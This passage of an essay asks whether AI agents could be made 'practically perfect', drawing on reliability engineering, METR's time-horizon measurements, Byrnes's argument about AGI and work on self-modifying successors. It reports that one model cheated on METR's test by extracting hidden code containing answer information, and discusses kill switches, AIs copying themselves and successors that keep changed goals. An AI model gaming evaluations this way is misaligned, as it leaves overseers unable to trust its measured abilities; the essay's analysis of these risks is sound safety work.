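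By "problem", Deutsch means a conflict between ideas, which need not involve a harmful error. An agent could face such conflicts forever but resolve almost all of them in a laboratory, as physicists did with the light from hydrogen.

Deutsch also argues that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood, so an AI could surpass them only in speed and memory. If he is right, even a superintelligent agent could make the same kinds of error as people. It might make them far less often, because it could criticise its own guesses millions of times before acting on one. But Deutsch's fallibilism applies to claims about error rates too. An agent might fail only once in a billion decisions, but the tests and arguments for that figure could contain a mistake.

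## What "practically perfect" would mean as a standard

An agent is practically perfect if we should expect no serious error over the whole period of use. To judge that, we have to decide which errors are serious, how much the design will be used and in what conditions. For the shop's login system, serious errors might be letting a stranger into an account or locking out every customer at once, while a misspelled button would not count.

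The chance that equipment never fails depends heavily on how much it is used. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, calculated the chance that three kinds of equipment would complete their service lives without a failure.

| Equipment | Uses in its service life | One failure in a million uses | One in 100 million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown system of one nuclear plant | 60 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
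| Critical system on 400 airliners | 3.6 million | 2.7% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5% |

The nuclear plant needs its shutdown system only twice a year, so even a system that fails once in a thousand uses would have a 94% chance of going 30 years without a failure. But one failure in a billion uses would be far too many for the cars.

These figures also apply only if the design is used in the situations its makers expected, in roughly the expected proportions. An attacker doesn't choose logins at random, so a failure rate per login is of little use in judging security. The chance that the system has any flaw an attacker can exploit is a better measure.

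### Targets in aviation and industry

Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The target rests on a requirement very like "practically perfect", which is that such failures should not be expected in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain how the requirement leads to the target. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems that could each fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 kinds of catastrophic failure. At one per billion hours, each kind has a 1% chance of happening during the fleet's life.

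But if each of a hundred kinds of failure has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected total is one catastrophe. The target is practically perfect for each kind of failure, but it is practically perfect for the whole aircraft only if most kinds are much rarer than the limit allows.

The international standard IEC 61508 covers safety equipment that depends on electronics and software. Its strictest level, SIL 4, allows equipment that seldom has to act one dangerous failure per 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. Equipment that works continuously is allowed one per 100 million to 1 billion hours, and the stricter end of that range matches the aviation target.

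If "practically perfect" means at most a 1% chance of a serious failure over all use, the login system for a single shop open for two years needs a rate below one failure in 1.75 million hours, which is about 570 times looser than the aviation target. If the same agent builds login systems for a million such shops, and the standard covers all of them together, the rate has to be a million times lower, or about 1,750 times stricter than the aviation target.

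### Why testing cannot show such rates

Suppose engineers run a design for n hours and it never fails. If it has a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of a run with no failures is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, engineers need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. If the design fails once during the test, they need about 540,000 years in total.

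Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly argued in 1993 that if all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for n hours without failing has an n/(n+t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. On that assumption, a login system that has worked for two years has a 50% chance of lasting two more, and about a 9% chance of lasting another twenty.

Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that even testing several copies of a system at once would take too long to confirm a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, testing one copy until it first failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

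Computing is much cheaper now, and a million simulated copies could complete 340,000 years of testing in about four months. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month could be tested in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. The harder problems are making the tests realistic and knowing which answers are right. If a simulator misrepresents the world in one situation in a million, its results can't support a claim of one failure in a billion. Littlewood and Rushby think realistic random testing can give strong evidence for failure rates down to about one in 10,000 uses. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

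Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers removed faults from a program one at a time. The program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would reach their target after 23 repairs, but with the program running at normal speed, the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. The faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find.

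Voting among separately written programs could produce very low failure rates if the programs failed independently, but engineers can't test that assumption either. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. In a hundred years of testing, engineers would probably see no joint failures. If they concluded that the programs failed independently, they would estimate the failure rate of a three-program vote at about one failure in three billion hours, which is over 300 times too low.

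Such rates may still be attainable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a system that failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements or the analysis behind them. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down. In some parts of their work, engineers can apparently achieve error rates too low to demonstrate by testing.

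### Arguing that a design has no faults

Software doesn't wear out, so a program with no faults won't fail however long people use it. Bertolino and Strigini use this to combine two kinds of evidence. If $P_0$ is the probability that a program has no relevant faults, and θ is its chance of failing on each use if it does have one, then

$$P(\text{no failure in }T\text{ uses})=P_0+(1-P_0)(1-\theta)^T$$

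As the number of uses grows, the second part shrinks towards zero but $P_0$ stays the same. Suppose engineers can show only that the airliners' critical system fails less than once in ten million flights. The chance that it fails at some point in the fleet's life could still be as high as 30%. If the engineers are instead 90% sure that the system has no faults, that chance is at most 10%, however long the fleet flies.

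The 90% is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini consider it plausible for a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a fixed limit, or for a narrow kind of failure that a proof rules out. Otherwise, engineers would need to know how many similar programs turned out to have no faults, and nobody was collecting those figures. An AI agent that built thousands of similar programs by the same method could supply them. If 300 independent programs from the agent all proved faultless, the 95% upper bound on its chance of producing a faulty one would be about 1%. But somebody would have to check all 300 thoroughly, because a program with an undetected fault would be counted as faultless.

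Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that engineers expect critical software to reveal no faults in final checks and no failures in use, so they can't judge a safety standard by how much it reduces either. The researchers propose experiments to test whether confidence that software is fault-free predicts operation without failures.

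Tests are still useful for finding faults that cause frequent failures. Ariane 5's guidance system was certain to fail on its first flight, so one realistic test would have exposed the fault. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a program is faultless and expects a faulty one to fail once in 100 uses. After 500 tests without a failure, she can be more than 99.9% sure. If she expects a faulty program to fail only once in a million uses, she is still only about 90% sure after the same tests.

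### Adding a simple backup

Few useful programs are simple enough for anyone to be confident that they have no faults, so Littlewood and Rushby consider pairing a complicated system with a very simple backup. One of them had worked on the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software and a target of no more than one failure per 1,000 demands. The backup uses hard-wired circuits and does much less, so an engineer could plausibly claim that its design had no faults.

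If both systems were complicated, engineers couldn't simply multiply their failure rates, because a demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the main system's failure rate, $p_A$, by the probability that the backup has any fault, $p_B$. The reactor is in danger only if the main system fails and the backup is faulty. Whether the backup is faulty doesn't change from one demand to the next, so for given $p_A$ and $p_B$, knowing this doesn't help predict whether the main system will fail on a particular demand. To be cautious, they assume a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does.

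In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and a reason to doubt one system may also be a reason to doubt the other. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that something affects both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. In their example, the main system fails on one demand in 1,000, the backup has a 1% chance of containing a fault, and C is one in 100,000:

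$$C+(1-C)\,p_A\,p_B\approx 10^{-5}+10^{-3}\times10^{-2}=2\times10^{-5}$$

The pair therefore fails on at most about one demand in 50,000. This bound assumes that engineers correctly identified the dangerous failures and tested the main system on realistic demands, and that C covers every doubt that applies to both systems.

If engineers reduced both $p_A$ and $p_B$ to one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby note that guidance for British nuclear plants recommends never claiming a probability below one in 100,000 for common causes. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the method to a "quasi-perfect" backup, one with failures too rare to matter in practice. This relaxes the requirement on the backup but doesn't remove causes of failure that affect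 both systems.

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 suffered this kind of shared failure. Both of its computers for moving fuel between tanks had known faults. Control went to the one rated healthier, but that computer couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system showed its warnings only if both computers had failed. Two engines stopped although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew made an emergency landing in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby blame a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health that affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning system.

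An AI agent could design a backup as easily as a main system, but it could put the same misunderstanding into both. In the reactor example, if the chance of this were one in 1,000, the backup would bring almost no measurable improvement. A backup can also act when it shouldn't. For example, a backup that locks an account after ten wrong passwords would limit guessing at the shop, but a prankster could use it to lock out other customers.

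### How far AI measurement has to go

Measurements of AI agents are still far from any of these standards. The research group METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for 50% and 80% success, based on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software.

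METR gives no 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks. Most would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a scoring error, a perfect agent scores 99%. Even without broken tasks, showing 99% reliability would take about 300 successes in a row on separate tasks, and showing a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion.

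The 50% horizons are already uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. eWeek (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated in METR's test, for example by extracting hidden code that contained information about the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

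Ord's constant-hazard model estimates horizons at higher reliability from the 50% horizon, without measuring them directly. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it. If the 50% horizon doubles every seven months, as Ord assumed, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon does. The horizon for one failure in a billion reaches that length about 17 years after the 50% horizon.

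These predictions depend heavily on the shape of the curve. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, later analysts fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve, in which the chance of surviving to time t is

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is less than 1. Hamilton (2026) estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve instead. The table shows what each curve would imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. The logistic curve is set to match the constant-hazard curve at 80%.

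| Curve | 80% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.6 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Logistic | 3.6 hours | 16 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Weibull with κ = 0.7 | 2.2 hours | 1.6 minutes | 4 seconds |

For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard means that more of the failures come early, so even short tasks are risky. At 99.9% reliability, the three horizon estimates differ by a factor of about 40. At one failure in a billion, all three curves give horizons of less than two thousandths of a second, which is shorter than any task.

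Differences between tasks can produce the same curves, and METR found large differences for GPT-5. Among tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A customer whose work falls in the first group might find the agent very dependable. But METR now runs each task six times, and six successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 39%.

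These numbers are for an agent working without the checks an engineer could add. An agent that fails one task in a hundred might still produce very safe designs if a proof checker rejected its bad attempts. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

### Work that nobody can specify

Engineers can measure a failure rate only if they know what counts as failure. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that knowing this will be a problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could do things like found and run a company on its own. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and instruments for use near the Sun.

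His colleagues knew exactly what each device had to do and what heat, vibration and radiation it would face. They built models that predicted each device's performance from its parts, then compared the predictions with simulations and laboratory tests. They wanted many measurements from the tests, because a device can pass while behaving differently from the model, and the difference may reveal something the engineers have overlooked. Their component for the Parker Solar Probe worked on its first trip through the Sun's outer atmosphere, although they could not rehearse it.

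Byrnes doubts that anyone could do the same for an AI that builds a company as Jeff Bezos built Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for running a modern cloud-computing business, because nobody had thought of one. Such an AI would be valuable because it could do things its makers couldn't describe in advance. But if it could take irreversible control of the world, it would have to behave well the first time it had the chance. Byrnes therefore considers the engineers' methods a bare minimum for AGI, though he doesn't know how to apply them.

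His argument is much weaker for recurring design problems, because the shop can specify that reset links expire and that failed logins have a limit, and the agent can test both. It is stronger when the shop tells an agent to find new ways of making money.

Byrnes also distinguishes reliability, how dependably a system works in the conditions it was built and tested for, from robustness, how well it works when conditions change. A car could be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. He is willing to believe that language models can become that reliable at a specific task, but notes that users can trick every model built so far into breaking its rules.

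One commenter wanted to start with narrow goals, such as making a single model response resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes answered that this was like engineering a car for the indoor track. He is right that meeting such a goal would not make an open-ended agent safe, but many customers need only a narrow agent. Another commenter suggested keeping the most capable AIs to confined work, such as writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

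Other commenters proposed specifying what the AI must not do. The law already does this for people, and engineers can define dangerous states, such as being outdoors in a thunderstorm, without describing everything a machine should do. Byrnes had anticipated part of this objection. He expects an AI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions to find loopholes, and if it obeys the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. The second point seems too strong, because a detailed list can settle cases on which well-meaning people disagree, as laws do.

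Troynikov, another commenter, would apply reliability engineering to things that engineers can measure, such as an AI's electricity and computing power. An isolated switch that cuts power to a data centre is far simpler than the AI inside it, so engineers could have much more confidence in the switch. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise recommend simple guards, similar to the backup at Sizewell B, that keep a system within safe limits. The power switch works only if somebody uses it in time and the AI has no copies elsewhere, so it protects against only some ways of losing control.

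Someone who had worked on very dependable computer systems argued that running a whole data centre of AIs has an advantage, because if 99.9% of them behaved well, engineers could use redundancy to contain the rest. Redundancy requires the AIs to misbehave independently, but copies of one model may all misbehave in the same unfamiliar situation.

A commenter with experience of large cloud services warned that, beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement costs far more than the last and requires leaving out features, making changes more slowly and monitoring the system more closely. The commenter expected competitors to overtake any company that pursued such improvements. This is a reason to doubt that companies will pay for practically perfect systems, though aircraft makers do pay for very high reliability when regulators require it of all of them.

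### Chains of successors

Practically perfect performance is hardest to define when an AI designs its own successor, which designs another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent has a reason to build a successor that shares its goal, because the successor will keep working toward it. But small risks of changing the goal compound with each redesign. To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion redesigns, the risk per redesign must average less than about 1 in 100 billion.

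Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that could approve successors by proof. Their agent takes an action only after proving that the action meets its goal. To trust a successor that reasons in the same way, it would have to prove that everything the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. The agent could trust a successor that used a weaker system of proof, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the problem, but left open how an agent should make decisions when it is uncertain about the world.

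A chain does not need an extremely low error rate from the start if each generation is better than the last at preserving its goals. Suppose the first redesign has a 1% chance of corrupting them and each later redesign has half the chance of the one before. Those chances add up to 2%, so the goals have about a 98% chance of surviving however long the chain becomes. If the chance stayed at 1%, the goals would have about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand redesigns. This is a strong argument against the claim that any long chain must fail, but it assumes that checking improves faster than the successors become harder to check.

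It also means that the early redesigns are the most dangerous. A successor with a faulty memory might notice and repair the fault, but one with changed goals would have little reason to change them back, and might use its better engineering to pass them on exactly to its own successors.

Preserving goals is useful to people only if the goals were right to begin with. Suppose the first AI has a 90% chance of having goals that people would endorse, and the chain has a 99% chance of preserving them. The last AI then has about an 89% chance of inheriting good goals, and perfect engineering would raise this only to 90%. In the other 10% of cases, better engineering might make things worse, since an AI that made more mistakes would be more likely to fail at anything harmful it tried to do.

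A standard for AGI would therefore have to cover the system's goals as well as its error rate. Byrnes expects the specification and tests to concern an AGI's motives more than its particular actions, but he says he doesn't know what they would look like.
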